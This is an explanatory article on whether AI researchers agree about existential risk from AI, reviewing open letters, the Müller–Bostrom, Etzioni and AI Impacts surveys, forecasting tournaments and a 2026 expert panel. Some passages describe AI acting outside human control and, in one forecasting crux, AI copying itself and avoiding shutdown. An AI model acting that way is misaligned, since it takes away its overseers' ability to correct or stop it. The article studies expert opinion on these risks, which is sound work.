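# Is there an expert consensus among AI researchers about existential risk from AI?

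## What a consensus would mean, and the 2016 dispute over whether one existed

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Most accounts of how this could happen involve superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, and loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot regain it. The subject reached a wide public in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking also issued warnings. Commentators soon looked to people who work on AI for their views. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) starts from a survey of much-cited AI scientists.

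An expert consensus on existential risk from AI could mean agreement that the risk deserves serious work, agreement on how probable it is, or agreement on what to do about it, such as funding research, regulating companies or refusing to build certain systems. Experts can agree on one of these and disagree on the others. Two researchers who both put the chance of catastrophe at 5% can still disagree sharply about a moratorium, and supporters of the same research program can give probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred. Experts could also agree that the risk is negligible, and in the mid-2010s some journalists reported that they did.

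In 2015, *Popular Science* told its readers that genuine AI researchers were not worried about superintelligence, and other outlets quoted the same few skeptics, usually Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a Slate Star Codex blog post from that year, responds with a list of prominent researchers who had taken the danger seriously, from Alan Turing to Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook. It then plays down the disagreement because both camps think human-level AI is a long way off and neither wants to ban research. That is probably a fair picture of 2015. But a list of names is weak evidence for either side, because whoever compiles it chooses whom to leave out.

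### Collective statements, 2009–2017

Groups of researchers had by then begun to publish joint views, and these seemed to point in opposite directions.

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, convened a panel on AI's long-term future, which met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. Its two chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panelists doubted there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The group that studied these fears wanted to tell the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. But the panelists also favored more research on understanding and verifying the behavior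 of complex systems, and some wanted closer study of the intelligence explosion.

The chairs reported "overall" skepticism, but at least one panelist disagreed. According to Slate Star Codex, David McAllester believed that machines would inevitably learn to build better versions of themselves, and he called that prospect incredibly dangerous. In slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency, and that its members had found warnings from outside the field alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, sentiment had changed among a good fraction of AI researchers because progress seemed to be speeding up.

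The best-known sign of that change was an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released it on January 11, 2015 (Galef, 2015, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*). Its signers agreed that research on making AI robust and beneficial is important and timely, and that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". This was milder than the warning about doom that newspapers often took it to be. The letter gives no probability and does not use the words "extinction" or "superintelligence". (The much shorter statement that many researchers signed in 2023 does mention extinction.) The wording was broad enough for Bostrom and Musk to sign alongside LeCun and Oren Etzioni, two of the most quoted skeptics.

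*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) reads like a rebuttal. Seventeen panelists, mostly AI researchers, wrote it for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-running project at Stanford. They found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". That claim is about the near term, since the project's standing committee had asked them to consider life in a typical North American city up to 2030. Elsewhere they went much further, writing that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible".

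Russell immediately told *MIT Technology Review* that he agreed there was no imminent threat but rejected the implication that there was no long-term risk (gotcha! reposted the story as *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe*). Three years later, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, he complained that the panelists had offered no argument for the claim of impossibility. He compared them to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

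The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are 23 short statements that participants worked out around a conference at the same Californian site. About 1,200 AI and robotics researchers have signed them. Principle 21 does name existential risks, and calls for planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact means severity weighted by probability, so a signer who thinks the probability is tiny could conclude that the risks warrant very little effort. Principle 19 begins "There being no consensus", and advises against strong assumptions about upper limits on what AI will be able to do. Signers therefore agreed that existential risk belongs on the agenda and that the field had no common view of how far AI could go.

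These four texts conflict less than their tone suggests. Etzioni and David Parkes, a computer scientist at Harvard, both sat on the 2009 panel, signed the 2015 letter and co-wrote the 2016 report. Neither contradicted himself, because someone can think a danger is remote and still want research on it. The texts do conflict on a narrower point, because "probably not even possible" is the sort of strong assumption that Principle 19 warns against.

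### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Signatures show what people are willing to endorse publicly, but finding out what everyone else in the field thinks requires a poll. The earliest poll cited in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) dates from the early 1970s, when the British AI researcher Donald Michie questioned 67 computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half thought the risk negligible, and most of the rest thought it substantial.

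Vincent Müller, also a philosopher, and Bostrom ran their own survey in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people from four groups:

- participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, mostly theorists and often critical of big claims about progress;
- participants in two 2012 conferences in Oxford on artificial general intelligence (AGI), most of whom do technical work and want the field to aim for general AI;
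- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, all published researchers;
- the 100 most-cited living authors in AI (the "top 100").

The survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which Müller and Bostrom defined as machine intelligence able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The later AI Impacts surveys define the same term much more strictly. Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The last two columns give the average probability respondents assigned to each of the two worst outcomes.

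| Group | Invited | Replied | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 (65%) | 12% | 24% |
| Greek association | 250 | 26 (10%) | 13% | 6% |
| Top 100 | 100 | 29 (29%) | 13% | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 13% | 18% |

The 18% in the bottom corner was widely quoted. It is a mean, or average, so a few very high answers can pull it up. The median, which is the middle answer when all are ranked, can be very different. In the same survey, the median answer for the year by which HLMI would have an even chance of existing was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because some people named very distant dates. Müller and Bostrom printed only means for the outcomes, so a reader of the paper cannot tell what the middle respondent thought about catastrophe.

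An average probability of 18% also doesn't mean that 18% of respondents expect a catastrophe. The average could come from 170 respondents who each answered 18%, or from 31 who were certain of catastrophe and 139 who ruled it out. Journalists confused the two early on. Sophos' *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat* (2015), an article on a security company's news site, makes this mistake in its headline. It also gives the number of experts surveyed as 550, which is roughly the number invited.

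The 18% is also conditional on HLMI being developed, so anyone who thought HLMI might never arrive would have to put the overall chance of catastrophe lower than the answer they gave. Müller and Bostrom blur this condition in their abstract, where they attach the combined one-in-three chance of a bad or extremely bad result to the development of superintelligence, although the question was about HLMI.

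Of the 170 replies, 115 came from the philosophy and AGI groups, whose conferences Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted. The two groups of established technical researchers gave much lower estimates, and their 55 replies together average about 7% for existential catastrophe. That is not reassuring for an outcome of this kind, but it is well under half of the headline figure, and it rests on very few people.

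Because 71 of the top 100 did not reply, nonresponse bias is a serious worry: people who answered the survey may hold different views from those who did not. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, refused to take part, and wrote that even formulating such a questionnaire was "biased and is a waste of time". If many people who shared his opinion also declined, the averages came out too high. To check for this, Müller and Bostrom wrote personally to 28 people who had not replied, and got three more answers. None of these suggested that nonrespondents expected HLMI later than respondents did, but three answers are too few to support much of a conclusion, as the two men more or less admitted. They also reported the comparison only for arrival dates, so it doesn't show whether the two groups differed on the question about harm.

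### Etzioni's survey and the reply to it

Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, objected to Bostrom's reliance on surveys like this one and gathered his own data. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI sent an anonymous one-question survey on his behalf in March 2016 to 193 of its fellows, a title for people with a long record of significant contributions to AI. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when the fellows thought "we will achieve" it.

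Eighty people replied, or 41%. That is a higher response rate than Müller and Bostrom got from their top 100, and the group was more clearly expert than their respondents as a whole. No one chose the next 10 years. Six people (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose never.

Etzioni published the result in *MIT Technology Review* on September 20, 2016, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He combined the last two groups to get 92.5% who expected superintelligence in more than 25 years or never. He then described anything over 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and treated it as no threat. That last step depends on the fellows themselves seeing no threat in something a generation or more away, which he did not test.

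Russell, who had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, did see a threat. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in the same magazine that fall. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, they pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive but reported the answers as if he had asked whether AI threatens humanity. By the same logic, they wrote, one could dismiss the catastrophic risks of climate change. They also noted that Bostrom's argument had never depended on superintelligence being close, and that Bostrom considered the dates in his own surveys too early. They added that the same 80 replies would have supported the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

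They also argued that the two surveys agree, and the results support this. The median top-100 respondent in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave HLMI an even chance by 2050, and only an even chance that machines would greatly surpass humans within 30 years after that. In 2016, someone with those beliefs would very likely have picked "more than 25 years" from Etzioni's four options.

Dafoe and Russell were plainly right on the main point, that asking when advanced AI will arrive cannot establish whether to worry about it. But their own evidence of worry was weaker than they made it sound. They wrote that more than half of the top-100 respondents saw at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad. That group had 29 respondents, so more than half could be as few as 15 people. The 15% also combines outcomes that are merely bad on balance with existential catastrophe,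 to which the group gave 8% on average.

Etzioni's answer options also led to a misreading in the other direction. "More than 25 years" covers both 2045 and the year 3000, and some fellows evidently meant a distant date. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reprints one fellow's comment: "Centuries most likely. But not never." Russell later overlooked this himself when he cited Etzioni's survey, along with Müller and Bostrom's, in an essay for BBVA OpenMind as evidence that most experts expect human-level AI this century. The survey's four answer options can't support that conclusion.

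Etzioni's published response, dated November 2, 2016, was short and friendly. He apologized for having quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He welcomed what he saw as agreement that claims about AI risk need data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining differences. He did not address the objection that his survey contained no question about a threat.

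His other remarks from that year suggest that he objected mainly to the sense of urgency. He told GeekWire that the notion of existential risk "just has no foundation". But he told Carmichael (2016), for *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years. Bostrom could have accepted that time frame without giving up any of his argument.

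Etzioni has since added safeguards to his position but kept its core. In a lecture the following year, *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, Etzioni (2017) argued that intelligence and autonomy are separate, and that the Go champion program AlphaGo is highly intelligent but has almost no autonomy. He still called for an "impregnable" off switch on every AI system and for regulation of AI's applications, though not of research. The forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarizes a later article in which he lists developments that should count as early warnings of human-level AI, including fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. When DeLollis (2025), in *The AI revolution*, asked him about the biggest myths in the field, the first he named was that AI is a being out to get people. He called AI a power tool and acknowledged that power tools can hurt people.

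## What surveys of published AI researchers found

The surveys by Müller and Bostrom and by Etzioni were small. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research organization, ran a larger survey, which she repeated in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly identical questions. Many of the figures people now quote about AI researchers' views on human extinction come from these surveys. The newest published answers date from October 2023. In June 2026 AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon".

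### Whom AI Impacts asked, and how

The first two surveys went to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 of them and received 738 replies (17%). For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues added three conferences and a journal. They found working email addresses for 18,459 authors and received 2,778 replies (15%).

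Researchers needed only one paper from the previous year to qualify, so the respondents were active in the field. They were not a senior group like the AAAI fellows Etzioni surveyed, since the median respondent had spent five years in their area of AI.

The team tried to keep people with strong opinions about AI risk from dominating the sample. In a pilot, they offered $50 to one random group and nothing to another. The paid group replied at a much higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. However, it named some of the researchers and linked to earlier surveys, so recipients could have guessed more about the subject.

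AI Impacts asked all respondents a version of Müller and Bostrom's question about the five long-run outcomes of HLMI. It defined HLMI more strictly, as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The worst outcome was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". It also asked each respondent one of three more direct questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 2023 answers were as follows.

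| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI turns out extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19% | 51% |
| AI causes it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% | 41% |

The last column depends on correcting a small error in the paper. Its body says that these respondents gave "greater than" 10% on the direct questions, while its abstract says "at least". The abstract must be right, because if 51% had answered above 10% on the control question, the median for that question would also be above 10%, which it is not.

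### One set of answers, three headlines

On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median answer was 5%, the mean was 16%, and 47% of respondents gave at least 10%. The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. For example, if five people answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%, their median would be 5% and their mean about 16%. Nearly half of respondents could give at least 10% while the median was 5% because hardly anyone chose a number between 5% and 10%. A journalist could accurately report any of the three figures, and readers would get quite different ideas of how worried the field is.

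Answers also depend on how the question is worded. Losing control of AI is one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction through loss of control can't be more probable than extinction from AI by any route. But respondents gave the narrower event a higher median and mean probability. The same thing had happened in 2022, with about 150 answers to each question, and AI Impacts suggested that the cause was either noise or people's tendency to find a more detailed story more likely. The gap reappeared in 2023 with several times as many answers, which makes noise a poor explanation.

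The mean answer to the "extremely bad" question, by contrast, is surprisingly low at 9%, given that the question covers at least as much as extinction and assumes that HLMI arrives. Perhaps dividing 100% among good and bad outcomes reminded respondents of the good ones.

These are framing effects, in which answers change with the wording of a question more than with its substance. The effects were even larger for dates. When Grace and colleagues asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% probability of HLMI, the combined forecast was 17 years. When they specified the number of years and asked for the probability, the combined forecast put HLMI 34 years away. In the combined forecast, machines had a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

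So the exact percentages aren't very reliable, but with each of the four wordings, at least half of respondents put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale at 5% or more.

The median probability researchers gave to an "extremely bad" outcome from advanced AI stayed at 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. The mean rose from 9% in 2016 to 14% in 2022, then fell back to 9% in 2023. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports that the share giving at least even odds to the worst outcome rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. The lower mean in 2023 suggests that alarm did not keep growing. The 2023 survey covered a wider pool of researchers, but this probably doesn't explain the drop, since those from the two original conferences answered much like the rest. Optimism did decline, with the median for "extremely good" outcomes falling from 20% in 2016 to 10% in both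 later surveys.

### What else the same researchers believed

In a 2023 survey (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, preprint), 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists, who thought bad outcomes more likely, gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. One respondent in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more.

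AI Impacts also asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research. Of the respondents, 44% said "to a large extent" and another 11% said "almost entirely". These answers are in some tension with the extinction figures but don't contradict them, because the question doesn't specify whose concerns or which risks. A respondent could think that most public fear comes from films and still see a 5% chance of a different kind of disaster.

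Seventy percent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016. The survey defined this research broadly, as any research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems, and listed work on existential risk as one example among several. Respondents agreed less about the pace of progress. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% chose faster progress and 27% chose the current speed. If anything, respondents slightly favored speeding up over slowing down, even though nearly half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar outcome.

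Respondents were similarly more likely to call a problem important than to give it priority over other work. They read Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable system may pursue a badly specified goal with disastrous results, so that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Just over half (54%) called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but only 31% thought it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI, and 30% thought it less valuable.

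### "Half of AI researchers"

The best-known product of these surveys is the slogan that half of AI researchers see a 10% or greater chance that humans go extinct "from our inability to control AI". Tristan Harris used it in "The AI Dilemma", a popular 2023 talk he gave with Aza Raskin, his fellow co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, according to BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go*. The physicist Max Tegmark repeated the claim in *Time* without the part about control. AI Impacts also lists a *New York Times* essay by Yuval Noah Harari and co-authors, and a column by Ezra Klein, among the pieces that cited the 2022 survey.

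The slogan is based on two results from that survey. Harris's wording matches the question about human inability to control AI, which 162 people answered. The median answer was 10%, so at least half gave 10% or more. The other result comes from the question about the long-run impact of HLMI, where 48% of 559 people gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability of at least 10%. Tegmark's version has weaker support, because the 2022 question about AI causing extinction by any route had a median answer of 5%.

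The 48% are about 268 people, or 6% of the 4,271 invited, but the slogan describes them as half of all AI researchers. It also omits the alternative of permanent disempowerment and the 25% of respondents who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero.

Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* counted three uses of the statistic in the talk and called it false. Upcarta's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* compared the 162 answers with the number of invitations and gave a response rate of 4%. This is itself a mistake, because the response rate was 17%. Only 162 people answered the question because AI Impacts put it to a random fraction of respondents, whose answers represent those of all respondents to within about eight percentage points. The 6% figure also doesn't show that the other 94% disagreed, since most of them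 never answered.

The 2023 survey was a fair test of the claim, with four times as many people as before answering the question about controlling AI. Again, about half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparably bad. On the other three wordings, the share was between 38% and 47%. Harris exaggerated a real finding, which is that between two-fifths and half of the researchers who answered gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance.

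### Objections to the method

People in the field criticized the 2023 results, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* includes several of their criticisms. Grace answered some of these criticisms in the article and replied at length in the FAQ in 2025.

Nonresponse is the most serious problem, since 85% of the people contacted in 2023 did not take part. Grace's best evidence that people with a strong interest in the subject didn't inflate the result is that the median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5% among respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The topic had come up in conversation a few times at most for these respondents, so they are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about it. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the subject.

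Her reply addresses one kind of bias, but the results could also be biased if people who find the whole subject silly stayed away. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part. About 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If everyone who refused on principle would have answered 0%, and the other nonrespondents resemble the respondents, a rough calculation puts the median below 5% only if the refusers make up more than about 16% of those who did not reply. AI Impacts considers even 10% unlikely, but its evidence is thin, consisting of a few known cases and the explanations of 12 people who declined the 2024 survey.

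In the FAQ, Grace points out that 95% of the people who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few can have quit because of the extinction questions. Only 73% finished the 2022 survey, which is the source of the slogan, but the answers to the extinction questions were almost the same in both years. This suggests that dropout did not distort the 2022 results on those questions much.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey, as she generally does with unsolicited requests for work. She suspected that junior people were more likely to respond, and she was right. Authors with more than 1,000 citations took part at 69% of the base rate. But their opinions were much the same, and 59% of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. People with 20 or more years in their field were somewhat less worried, with 48% giving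 it at least that chance. Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, which the FAQ does not address.

Dietterich complained that many questions take an "AI-doomer" perspective, and in particular that some ask people to assume HLMI will be built. The question about "extremely bad" outcomes does include that assumption, but the three direct questions about extinction do not, and their mean answers were higher. Grace adds that half of respondents had considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. Critics noted that AI Impacts has taken money from Open Philanthropy and other funders associated with effective altruism, a movement much concerned with AI risk. Grace replied that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so AI Impacts has little reason to please its funders.

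Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it because it asks about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Grace told Scientific American that it is still worth knowing whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern. In the FAQ, she concedes that nobody can tell which disasters respondents had in mind. Some wrote in outcomes other than extinction, and she thinks they may have meant only a small share of their probability for literal extinction. This is a reason to doubt the many headlines about a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

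AI researchers are not trained forecasters, and Dietterich doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Grace largely agrees and calls the estimates rough, but she defends them by arguing that policy has to be based on somebody's guesses. She also argues that even inaccurate estimates refute the old claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

Ezra Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that college graduates gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". If AI researchers behave the same way, one who answers 5% could mean a far smaller probability. Grace thinks this is unlikely because someone who means 0.0001% and wants to give a whole number would type 0 or 1. She also notes that researchers who have thought more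 about the subject, and so have had more chances to revise a careless number, give somewhat higher answers. Both arguments are reasonable, but repeating Karger's experiment with AI researchers would provide stronger evidence.

### Other surveys

Grace and colleagues summarize several surveys in which other teams asked similar people different questions, including one that Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran in 2019 and published in 2022 as *Forecasting AI Progress*. Zhang's team approached 2,652 NeurIPS and ICML authors, and 524 took part. The median probability for "extremely bad" outcomes was 2%, less than half of what AI Impacts found among authors at the same conferences both before and after. Worry may have dipped temporarily, but Zhang's team had also changed the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which may be enough to explain the difference because these answers are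 so sensitive to wording.

Julian Michael and colleagues, in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), surveyed people who publish on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Of the 327 respondents, 36% agreed it is plausible that decisions by AI could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". The respondents were about 5% of the target group, a much lower response rate than AI Impacts got. "Plausible" is also imprecise, so two people who both put the chance at 3% could give opposite answers. In 2023, the Generation Lab instead asked 216 computer science professors how they felt about where AI will end up, and 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic, while 17% were pessimistic.

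In a 2025 survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers by Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London, about 3% named existential risk as their main worry. Of the survey results, this one most appears to contradict the claim about half of AI researchers.

But the two surveys measure different things. A researcher who thinks AI is 90% likely to flood the internet with falsehoods and 5% likely to cause human extinction may well name misinformation as the main worry, because it is nearly certain and already happening. That 5% estimate would still put the researcher in the upper half of AI Impacts' respondents. A question about the main worry also records only first choices, so if every researcher ranked existential risk second, the result would be 0%. In 2023, 86% of AI Impacts' respondents also said that the spread of false information deserves substantial or extreme concern, a larger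 share than for any other scenario listed.

Grace objects to the London survey on other grounds. AI Impacts puts its response rate at 4% and notes that the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. Even if the 3% is exactly right, it measures researchers' priorities rather than the probability they would give to extinction. The AI Impacts figures do measure that probability, but a researcher can answer 10% and still spend no time worrying about extinction.

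## What forecasting panels and polls of specialists found

The researchers who answered the AI Impacts surveys did so individually and did not have to defend their answers. In a forecasting tournament, participants give reasons for their estimates, read what others have written, argue and revise. Organizers can also recruit people for their skill at prediction, which AI researchers may not have. If estimates vary so much because people answer carelessly or don't know the other side's case, a tournament should bring the estimates closer together.

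### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran such a tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters, people whose predictions in earlier tournaments were unusually accurate, and 80 experts on AI, other specific threats or existential risk in general. (The institute's summary of the AI results swaps these two numbers.) Over four stages, participants made individual forecasts and then refined them in teams, with prizes for good written arguments.

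Nobody can wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so for distant events the institute used "reciprocal scoring". Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and scored higher the closer they came. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the summary with the institute, gives these median forecasts for 2100:

| Group | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | AI causes extinction |
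|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI experts (30 and 29) | 12% | 3% |
| Top-scoring fifth of superforecasters (16) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| Top-scoring fifth of AI experts (5) | 3% | 0.24% |

"Extinction" included any fall in the human population to below 5,000. The experts on existential risk in general gave a median probability of 4.75% for extinction caused by AI, which was higher than the AI specialists' median.

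The 3% figure for AI experts comes from 29 people, who were probably not typical of the field. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out before the end.

In both groups, the people who were best at guessing others' answers were less worried than their colleagues. Guessing well might be a sign of good judgment, but there were only five top-scoring AI experts, and the superforecasters scored higher mainly because they predicted one another's answers well, which is easier in a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

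### Why discussion did not close the gap

Few participants changed their minds over four months of argument. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect that participants were looking for support for what they already believed. As evidence, they note that the people most concerned about AI made extreme forecasts only about the distant future, where they could not soon be proved wrong, and overestimated how worried others were. Some participants instead blamed practical problems. They recalled comment threads full of anonymous usernames, and one said that feedback often took more than a week to arrive.

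In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. They read, argued online and held video calls over eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The institute reports that the skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Persuasion explained little of that drop, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

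The institute found the concerned participants through Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and the wider effective altruism community, so the 20% is not an estimate for AI experts in general. The project was meant to find out why people disagree. It ruled out simple misunderstanding, because each side could summarize the other's arguments well. It also ruled out disagreement over whether AI would become highly capable, because both sides thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100.

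They disagreed about what would happen after that. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that killing every human would remain difficult even for advanced AI. The concerned participants reasoned from the history of other species, many of which died out after a more intelligent one arrived. They also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments, while skeptics wanted to see dangerous behavior demonstrated.

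The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between the two sides from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, so evidence from this decade is unlikely to settle the argument.

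The two sides were much closer on whether the danger deserves attention. The median skeptic saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a population collapse or very low human well-being over the next thousand years, while the median concerned participant saw a 40% chance. One skeptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". When the institute asked superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

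### Who was right about the first few years

When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's short-range forecasts, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and experts 24.6%. One of these outcomes was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

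This counts slightly in the AI experts' favor. All four questions concerned how quickly AI would improve at tests, so they are closer to one trial than to four. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had no clear relation to their views on long-term risk.

By their own reasoning, superforecasters who now expect faster progress should still raise their estimates. In a survey after the tournament, they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. Without that condition, the same people had put the chance of AI-caused extinction at 0.225%. The AI experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6% with the condition. The ratio between the two groups' estimates fell from about nine to six, but the difference grew from about 1.8 to 5 percentage points, so agreeing on the date would not by itself close the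 gap.

### The 2026 expert panel

The institute now runs a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 339 experts from industry, academia and other fields. Many of them do not build AI. Of the 277 who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), an early round, 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 worked at policy think tanks.

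Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 as 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is still a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. Panelists thought speed mattered because faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

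A catastrophe of this size would kill more than 800 million people but could leave over seven billion alive, so these are not probabilities of extinction. Neither number is the panel's overall estimate. The 10% applies only if AI overtakes the best humans by 2030, so anyone who quotes it without that condition is assuming this will happen.

Four years earlier, the tournament's AI experts had put the chance of a catastrophe of the same size at 12% without assuming very fast progress. The 2026 panel gave a lower figure even with that assumption. The most likely reason is that the institute asked different people, since little about AI between 2022 and 2026 gave experts reason to worry less.

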